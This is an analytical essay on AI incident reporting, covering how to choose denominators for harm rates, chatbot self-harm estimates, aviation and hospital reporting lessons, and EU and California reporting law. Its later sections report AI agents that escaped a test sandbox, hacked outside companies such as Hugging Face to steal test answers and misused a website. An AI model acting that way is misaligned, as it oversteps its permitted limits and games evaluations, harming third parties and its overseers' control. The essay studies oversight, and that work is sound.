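The smallest unit is the *model output*, meaning every risk score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds, and current records aren't enough to determine which contributed to a particular harm. The next is the *assisted decision*, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if their electronic records marked them, but most records don't. The broadest is the *patient encounter* in which any AI system was active. It is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but it counts a visit in which AI sorted the paperwork the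 same as one in which AI was the main basis for the diagnosis.

Suppose a hypothetical tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, contributes to 12 harmful treatment delays in a year. During that year, it is used in 10,000 hospital stays, assists 20,000 decisions and produces 2 million risk scores. That is 1.2 delays per thousand stays, 0.6 per thousand decisions or 0.006 per thousand scores. If the manufacturer had the tool recalculate each score every minute instead of every hour, the rate per score would fall by a factor of 60, even if patients still had the same 12 delays.

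Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output implies that the model's maker is responsible for harm, while a rate per decision also reflects how clinicians respond to the model's advice. Showing that the AI caused the harm would require a comparison with unassisted care, which none of the three rates provides. Santoro also wants any rate broken down by race, gender and insurance status, since an acceptable average can hide a much worse rate for one group.

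### Choosing the question before the denominator

Of the seven candidates, opportunities for a given harm come closest to what exposure means, and the others are substitutes for it. Mengesha and colleagues offer a method, called SORT, for defining those opportunities before anyone looks for numbers. The analyst fills in four parts of a question, here for chatbots and self-harm:

| Part | What it specifies | In the self-harm case |
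|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator. The analyst estimates both for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts. If the top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, the case falls into Tier 4 and the analyst abstains from estimating. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it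 shows where data are missing.

If the estimates are good enough, the method classifies a harm by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. The harm is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.

### The self-harm estimate, step by step

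The self-harm estimate mentioned earlier came from applying this method. Mengesha and colleagues found no Tier 1 source for it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which would be a hopeless basis for an estimate of conversations. They turned to Tier 2 and built the figures from OpenAI's data:

1. *Users.* ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were in the US. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gives 34 million US weekly users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
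2. *Relevant conversations.* Applying OpenAI's 0.15%, and counting one conversation per affected person per week, gives about 51,000 a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.
3. *Harmful conversations.* From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
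4. *Harm per exposure.* Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 4/2.4 ≈ 1.67, and relevant ones by 12/4 = 3. Harm per exposure therefore changed by a factor of 1.67/3 ≈ 0.56, a fall from 60% to 33%.

The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, which equals about 1.76 and would mean that chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation. The correct division, 1.7/3, gives about 0.57, which is close to the paper's answer of 0.55 and supports its classification of the harm as mitigating.

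The four-step estimate adds less to what OpenAI had already published than it appears to. Step 3 multiplies the relevant conversations by a failure rate, and step 4 divides by the relevant conversations again, which leaves OpenAI's failure rate averaged over the months of each year. The growth in users affects only how much weight each month gets.

Those failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, and OpenAI warns that the rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The trend may be more reliable. In OpenAI's automated tests, failures fell from 23% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version, a drop of about 60%. OpenAI estimates a 65% drop in real use. Mengesha and colleagues also assume a larger fall in August, from 60% to 20%,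 but no such check supports it.

The exposure estimate also depends on a share that OpenAI measured once, in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots between those years, the number of relevant conversations more than tripled. OpenAI's definition, which requires explicit signs of planning or intent, is also narrower than the question, which covers anyone seeking support about self-harm.

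SORT compares periods, so any bias in the data has to stay constant between them. Even good data can fail that condition. For example, Mengesha and colleagues compare federal crash counts for self-driving cars in 2024 and 2025, but NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in the middle of 2025. The self-harm estimate can't be used to rank developers, because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot.

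### Why AI models are harder to measure than cars

A robotaxi company builds or fits out the car, runs the software and keeps the logs, but with AI models, several companies may each see part of what happened. A bank's customer-service agent might use a model from one developer, instructions from a software firm and tools that the bank controls. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group requests from such customers into sessions, and that it may not see human checks that happen later. If the agent gives a customer bad advice, one list might count the incident against the model's developer and another against the bank. The denominator has to count use on the same basis. Dividing every incident involving a model by the conversations in its developer's own app would count harm from thousands of products but use from only one.

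Versions cause a similar problem, because a single chat can involve several models, whereas a car runs one software release on a given trip. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT explained that the system may switch models message by message when a conversation turns to a sensitive subject. An evaluator would therefore have to count messages to calculate a rate for each model. But OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages that look ordinary on their own, so a single message is too small a unit to identify many of the dangerous conversations.

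Some use leaves no central record, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it on a private computer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that developers of such models are poorly placed to observe incidents, so reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy them. Their proposal could improve the numerator, but much of the use would remain uncounted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* had to estimate exposure to deepfakes from the stars that programmers give to open-source projects they like on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars don't measure how many fake videos people made with a project.

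A denominator for deliberate misuse is even harder to find, because attackers don't report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after AI-enabled cyberattacks, but abstained from giving an estimate because the data were too poor. In Verizon's annual breach data, recorded breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between two successive years, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the firm was unknown in about 70% of cases, so breaches at large firms may not have fallen. No source separated attacks that used AI from the rest. The denominator was even harder to measure, since it should include every attack that failed or that nobody noticed. The recorded data contain few failed attacks, since about 96% of the recorded incidents at large firms in the second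 year were breaches.

Mengesha and colleagues also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that about 5% of fraud victims complain to a public body or consumer group. Measuring exposure would require knowing how many people saw a fake video and ignored it. The number of internet users is available, but it has hardly changed since 2023, so using it as the denominator would make any rise in complaints look like a rise in danger. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the number of attempts grew faster than the number of victims, but they had no data to confirm this.

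Other harms stay hidden because they happen in private. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Without the chat log, nobody investigating her death could have known that a chatbot was involved. Finding similar conversations to count in the denominator is just as difficult, because it requires searching millions of private chats, usually with an automated classifier.

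OpenAI acknowledges that its classifier must produce some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. These false alarms can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose that 100 conversations involve real risk and the chatbot responds badly in ten. If the classifier finds all 100 but also flags 100 harmless ones, the measured failure rate is 5% instead of 10%. If a rival's chatbot behaved the same way but its classifier raised no false alarms, its measured failure rate would be twice as high.

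### What the developers publish

As of late 2026, the main developers publish a lot about use and safety, but in units that don't match. OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users by the week, and Google counts Gemini's by the month. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a figure of more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September. The February update contained no new estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent, so OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% is now more than a year old. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with that estimate because its definitions and tools keep changing. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had published no equivalent share for Gemini by May 2026.

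A 2025 Anthropic study found that 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were "affective", a category that includes coaching, counselling and companionship. Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted weekly users. Converting the units would not make the two figures comparable, because most people who ask for coaching are not at risk of suicide.

In Anthropic's published tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations and to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. OpenAI's 91% for GPT-5 isn't directly comparable, because each company wrote its own test and its own definition of a good answer. The gap between Anthropic's two results shows how much the choice of test matters even for a single model.

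Enforcement counts are no better as a measure of harm. A February update from Anthropic (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and an August update from Anthropic (2025) lists 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Fewer users may have broken the rules, or Anthropic may have caught a smaller share of those who did. Neither update gives the number of active accounts.

Two developers' figures are most comparable in reports that follow a format set by an outside body. OpenAI and Anthropic both count the items they send to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and both report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) uses the templates that the law requires, but only for services within the law's scope. These figures still depend on how hard each company looks, and they don't come with a matching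 measure of use.

None of these published figures allows a fair comparison of harm rates between two developers. For suicide risk, two companies would first have to agree on what counts as a relevant conversation and a bad response, then show how often their classifiers miss real cases or flag harmless ones. Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the most complete record of exposure often has an interest in the result. They don't think this interest invalidates a company's own evaluation, but they want the company to disclose its definitions and assumptions and, where feasible, let outsiders repeat the analysis.

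## Where do the two jobs conflict?

Even if AI companies agreed to publish matching figures, someone would still have to decide what they report, when, and to whom. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting schemes in nine safety-critical industries and found that few combine learning from incidents with holding companies responsible for them, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A scheme meant both to find defects and to rank developers involves similar choices, most of which have a workable compromise. The hardest choice is whether to publish developers' names, because a ranking gives companies a reason to report less.

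### Which events to report

A defect investigator wants a low, open-ended reporting threshold because nobody can list in advance all the faults to look for. The FAA used one for near midair collisions. According to *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore, 1987), the agency set no minimum distance and counted any event in which a pilot believed that two aircraft had come too close. An evaluator comparing companies needs a fixed threshold that everyone applies in the same way, and pilots' impressions don't provide one. The FAA warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

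A scheme can have both thresholds if it divides events into two classes. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring AI companies to report a narrow class of severe events and leaving other reports voluntary. An evaluator would count only the severe events, and an investigator would read all the reports. The IIHS proposal for a shorter minor-crash form follows the same logic. However, severe events are rare, so an evaluator would wait longer for enough of them to compare two companies.

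Near-miss counts are a poor substitute for scarce accident data. US pilots reported 758 near midair collisions in 1985, up from 589 the year before, yet there were only 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Moore notes that near-miss figures usually mix near-catastrophes with events that posed little danger. Even counts of the most serious near misses are hard to interpret. Near misses of less than 100 feet involving commercial aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986, and the NTSB gave this as one reason for asking the FAA to reduce air traffic. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 23% of the time. Such a rise is a fair reason to look for a fault in air traffic control, but it is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous.

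A near miss can also mean that a safeguard worked. Howell and colleagues found that the odds of a report describing no harm were about three times as high in hospital pharmacies as elsewhere. Pharmacists check prescriptions closely and catch errors before the patient takes the drug, though pharmacies may also make more mistakes. Similarly, an AI company with a good last-minute filter would record near misses where a rival without one would record incidents. Investigators should therefore collect near misses, but evaluators should leave them out of rankings.

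### What to put in a report, and when to file it

An investigator learns most from a narrative, while an evaluator needs coded fields, such as the type of harm and its severity, that a computer can count. One report can contain both. NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* contains the reporters' own accounts, with identifying details removed, and codes added by expert analysts. Having analysts choose the codes is more consistent than asking each reporter to do it, but it is slow. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter the database.

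In English hospitals, whoever files an incident report also codes it. Nearly every report that Howell and colleagues examined had a written description, a category and a degree of harm, but only 63% included the patient's age and 16% the reporter's type of job. An evaluator adjusting for age would have to discard more than a third of the reports. Howell and colleagues suspect that most of the value is in the written descriptions, and suggest that local reporting focus on why incidents happen rather than how often.

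Coded fields also have to match across schemes. Dixon and Frase (2024) found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the two main public databases of AI incidents classified harm differently, which made their entries hard to compare. They recommend a standard set of core fields, with additions for each industry.

The best time to file a report also differs between the two jobs. An investigator wants to hear of a fault within days, even if many details are wrong, whereas an evaluator would rather wait for verified records. Until 1985, the FAA waited for inspectors to investigate near-miss reports before adding them to its database. Some reports were left out because inspectors never investigated them, and others because they never reached headquarters. In January 1985, the agency began logging every report on arrival and giving inspectors 90 days to investigate it.

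Wei and Heim suggest something similar for severe AI incidents, where the company files a short first report and amends it later. This works for both purposes if evaluators wait until every company has had the same time to complete its records. Otherwise, a company that withdraws mistaken reports quickly would look safer than one that withdraws them slowly.

### When the rules change

Investigators need new reporting rules as new kinds of fault appear. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews of what companies must report. They cite California's data-breach law, which the state has amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. But each such change can mislead an evaluator, because the number of reported incidents can rise or fall even when safety hasn't changed.

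The FAA's 1985 reform made its near-miss counts harder to compare with those of earlier years in two ways. The agency began to include near misses it learned of through controllers' errors or pilots' departures from instructions. These made up only 19 of that year's 777 near misses, so Moore could subtract them. But the FAA had also put new emphasis on reporting, and nobody could tell how many of the remaining 758 reports were due to that.

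A regulator can limit the harm to safety comparisons by adding new categories and leaving the old ones unchanged. If an old category has to change, companies could report under both definitions for a year. Evaluators could then see how much of any jump in reported incidents came from the new definition.

### Who may report

Outsiders often have information that a company lacks. In the study of wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. A government website alone would miss much of this information. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. An investigator therefore wants several reporting channels that anyone can use.

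Open channels are bad for comparing safety because a famous chatbot has more users and journalists watching it than an obscure one, and so draws more reports. An evaluator needs reports from a defined group with equal duties, such as every developer above a certain size. Both approaches can work together if each report includes its source. The evaluator can then count only the developers' reports and use the public's reports as an independent list to estimate what share of incidents the developers' reports capture.

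### How a ranking can reduce reporting

The developers A and B, whose agents do office work, show what can happen when someone publishes reported rates by name. B's agent is the more dangerous one, but it looks safer because B reports so few of its incidents. Suppose that customers choose whichever developer has the lower reported rate. A has two ways to get ahead of B:

| | Incidents per million hours | Capture | Reports per million hours | Chance that a defect behind three incidents appears in at least one report |
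|---|---|---|---|---|
| A today | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 99.9% |
| A with a safer agent | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| A with weaker monitoring | 2 | 45% | 0.9 | 83% |
| B today | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 49% |
| B with better monitoring | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 99.9% |

A can halve the harm its agent does, which may take a year of research, or review half as many logs, which saves money. Customers would see the same reported rate of 0.9 either way. B has a strong reason not to improve its monitoring, because better monitoring would more than quadruple its reported rate even though its agent would be no more dangerous.

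The last column shows the loss in defect detection, assuming that each incident has the same independent chance of being reported. The loss is greatest for new defects. If a defect has caused only one incident, weaker monitoring at A cuts the chance of a report from 90% to 45%, at the point when a repair would prevent the most harm.

A company can do this without lying, by interpreting "incident" narrowly or deleting its records sooner. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear it will be used against them in court. A legal duty to report solves only part of the problem, because a company can't report what it doesn't know, as Ford's two fatal crashes showed.

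### Aviation: confidentiality in exchange for reports

ASRS is the best-known attempt to remove people's reasons for not reporting. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Similar wording had already confused some United Airlines crews. The FAA responded in 1975 with its own reporting programme, but after six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information". The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over in April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month at first.

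NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the limits of this protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for more details before they remove all identifying information and destroy the original report.

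By the end of 2023, ASRS had received more than 2 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. One alert from 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait to land. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it in different directions, a fault that one report from a confused pilot is enough to reveal. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it should have the charts corrected by early October.

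Nobody can use the public reports to rank airlines, because NASA removes the names of companies as well as people (NASA, 2021). The reports are also a poor measure of safety over time. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The offer of immunity also affects who reports, since it gives pilots who have broken a rule an extra reason to file. When NASA wanted to track incident rates, it paid for a separate survey of 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004, according to SpaceNews, but a committee of the National Academies advised against using the survey's published data for rates or trends.

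Confidentiality can also make defects harder to find. Until 1995, ASRS also removed the make and model of the aircraft, so researchers using its database could not have found a fault confined to one type. An AI reporting scheme that hid the model and version would have the same weakness.

The jump from no reports to 400 a month is only one case, and NASA's programme may have differed from the FAA's in other ways. The case also involved individuals who feared punishment, whereas an AI company would fear losing customers. Confidentiality does not guarantee reports either. When the US railway regulator copied ASRS, with NASA again in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that such a programme would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run it.

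### English hospitals: what a reporting rate reflects

English hospitals provide a more direct test of what a high reporting rate means. Besides death rates, Howell and colleagues had a national staff survey, in which about 400 people at a typical trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) answered questions about incidents. They compared the answers with each trust's reporting rate, using nearly 400,000 reports from 2011:

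| What staff said in the survey | Correlation with the trust's reporting rate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| I have reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff hear what changed as a result of reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
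| The trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

The correlation between reporting rates and seeing incidents is the weakest in the table, though it should be the strongest if the rates mainly reflected how often things went wrong. Reporting rates correlate better with how a trust treats people who report, which fits the idea that fear reduces reporting. But even encouragement accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' ranking by reporting rate. With roughly 150 trusts, the true correlation for seeing incidents could be as high as 0.25, so the survey doesn't prove that encouragement matters more.

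Hospitals record so few harmful errors that small changes in reporting behaviour could outweigh differences in safety. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' case notes which found that the English system recorded only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A hospital that went from recording 5% to 10% would double its reported rate even if it harmed no more patients. The problem does not disappear as reporting grows. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, found no correlation between high reporting rates and poor outcomes, which they blamed on low reporting. Howell and colleagues still found no correlation after the number of reports had multiplied.

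None of this evidence shows how publishing a ranking affects reporting. England's experience suggests that the effect depends on how people interpret a high number. In March 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which ran the reporting system, began publishing a summary for each trust. The agency presented frequent reporting as a sign of a strong safety culture and said that publication should improve reporting (NPSA, 2009). The number of reports kept growing, as it had before 2009, so publication may not have caused the growth, but naming hospitals clearly did not stop staff from reporting.

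In 2016 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Learning from mistakes league* ranked NHS trusts on their openness. It rated 120 trusts outstanding or good and 32 as having a poor reporting culture, according to BBC News' *NHS trusts ranked on learning from mistakes*. A ranking like this removes the reward for not reporting, but it doesn't measure harm. If it credited hospitals for the number of reports, they could also raise their rank by filing trivial ones. Howell and colleagues expected safer hospitals to report more but found no such pattern, so a high reporting rate is not evidence of safety either.

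### The case for publicity

Supporters of publicity can reply that confidentiality protects bad companies along with honest ones. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. A company that knows its failures will stay private has less reason to spend money preventing them, and customers can't avoid a dangerous product if they don't know which one it is.

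The best evidence for this view comes from data breaches. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The study is persuasive because the complaints came from consumers, so companies could not lower the figures by failing to report breaches. However, it measured the effect of requiring reports and did not test the effect of a ranking.

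Outside scrutiny can also improve the data, as it did with the FAA's near-miss figures. In 1981 the government fired three-quarters of the agency's air traffic controllers for striking. Afterwards, the FAA often cited a fall in near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, didn't believe this and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original reports from three of the agency's nine regions. Many had never been entered in the database. The FAA later raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and acknowledged that near misses had been rising since the strike. Without public access to the original reports, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The case also shows the danger of treating report counts as a safety score, since the FAA had little reason to look for missing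 reports while the low figures supported its claims.

Publicity is therefore most useful for harms that companies can't hide and for failures to report. It is riskier when the published figure depends on how hard each company looks for incidents, because a company can appear safer by looking less. An evaluator could remove that incentive by independently estimating the share of incidents each company finds and correcting for it, but this requires access to the company's records.

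Without such access, running two schemes is safer. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability, and aviation already works this way. NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and gives them no immunity, but keeps reports of lesser events confidential. For AI, a regulator could publish severe incidents with the developer's name and punish concealment. A separate body with no power to punish could receive reports of near misses and early warnings in confidence. Gailmard and colleagues would also protect companies that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent. The confidential reports would be useless for ranking, but few companies would send them if they expected to be ranked on them.

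### What helps with both jobs

Some improvements help both jobs. If every report names the exact version of the system, an engineer can see which update introduced a fault, and an evaluator can leave out versions no longer in use. Removing duplicates also helps both. ASRS combines all reports of the same event into one record, so an investigator can read the captain's account next to the controller's, and anyone counting events counts each event only once.

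Clear definitions also help, and a definition can be broad without being vague. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to give NHTSA. In one case, a manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled vehicles for it. Vague wording can hide a defect from investigators, and it also skews safety comparisons in favour of companies whose lawyers interpret the rules most aggressively.

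Exposure data, which help an investigator tell a trend from a few isolated complaints, also help in judging how urgent a fault is. Gailmard and colleagues consider usage statistics essential for deciding which incidents to deal with first. Suppose an AI company receives five reports in a month about each of two faults that cause similar harm. One is in a feature that people used 10 million times that month, and the other is in a trial version of a new feature that people used 10,000 times. The number of reports gives no reason to repair either fault first. But if the company is about to release the new feature to everyone, and use rises to 10 million times a month, the fault would produce about 5,000 reports a month at the same rate. The company should fix that fault first and delay the release until then.

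## Which job do AI incident reporting laws serve?

No EU or US rule on reporting AI incidents requires developers to state how much people used the system that failed. Without that figure, nobody can calculate incident rates from the reports, so the rules can't support a ranking of developers. Their drafters mainly wanted early warning. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the aims in the European Commission's draft guidance on one of these reporting rules: to warn authorities early, hold providers accountable, speed up corrective measures and increase transparency. The list doesn't include comparing providers. It is less certain whether the rules deliver early warning, and an incident from the summer of 2026 is a good test.

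### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local, reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had announced the breach a few days before OpenAI did, according to KQED, and one of the models involved was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

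The breach injured nobody, but it exposed a fault in how OpenAI contained its agents and showed that the agents were willing to attack an outside company for the sake of a test score. A scheme built to find defects should catch an event like that.

### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to the national authority in the country where they happened. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most capable models, to report incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

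Both duties depend on the term *serious incident*. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

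The definition therefore leaves out near misses. If the father who asked the invented chatbot Alder for a dose reads the label and stops before giving it, Alder's developer has nothing to report. DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

Article 73 gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This last requirement helps in finding defects, because a quick software update can destroy the evidence.

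The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, calls the template extensive and warns of fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that fail to report.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one of these rules, the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 relies on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably produce few reports before then.

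Article 55 is already in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its central requirement, which is to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does:

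| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, reports should also describe the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the signatory's response and the root cause, as far as the signatory knows them. They should include patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as earlier near misses. Signatories update each report until they have resolved the incident. Of the rules in force, these come closest to collecting the information an engineer needs to trace a fault.

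The Commission has a separate template for these reports. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report. The AI Office may ask a developer for usage figures, much as NHTSA can ask a carmaker for mileage, but these figures are not a routine part of an incident report. The Act doesn't require the office to publish the reports.

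### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office under the Act, but may not have been obliged to. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the four listed outcomes. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future breaches may not be.

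OpenAI may have reported the breach because it has signed the Code of Practice, which names cyberattacks. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the company filed no report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The company also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

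Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to events like these, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Anthropic's agents had also broken into three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

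The Commission may go further. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

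These investigations could reveal more about the faults than the original filing did, but they could also discourage other developers from reporting incidents. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked. The reported plans for formal investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be good reasons for leaving Google out, but a developer deciding whether to report its next incident will notice the omission.

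### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days from discovery to report a *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets out the kinds of incident that count:

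1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's *weights* (its trained parameters) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

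A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary product faults therefore fall outside the law, however much total harm they do. If Alder's dosing error put a hundred children in hospital in separate incidents, Alder's developer would not have to report it to California.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm that the breach did not cause, so only the fourth, which does not require such harm, could apply. Whether it applies depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls, and on whether a test of hacking skill was "designed to elicit" that behaviour. LawAI, a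 legal research institute, considers the answer far from clear.

Even a report that met the threshold might contain little. The law requires the office's form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't require the model's version, the logs or a root cause. A good description could include some of this, and officials can ask for more, but the required items cover much less than NHTSA's questions to Waymo about school buses.

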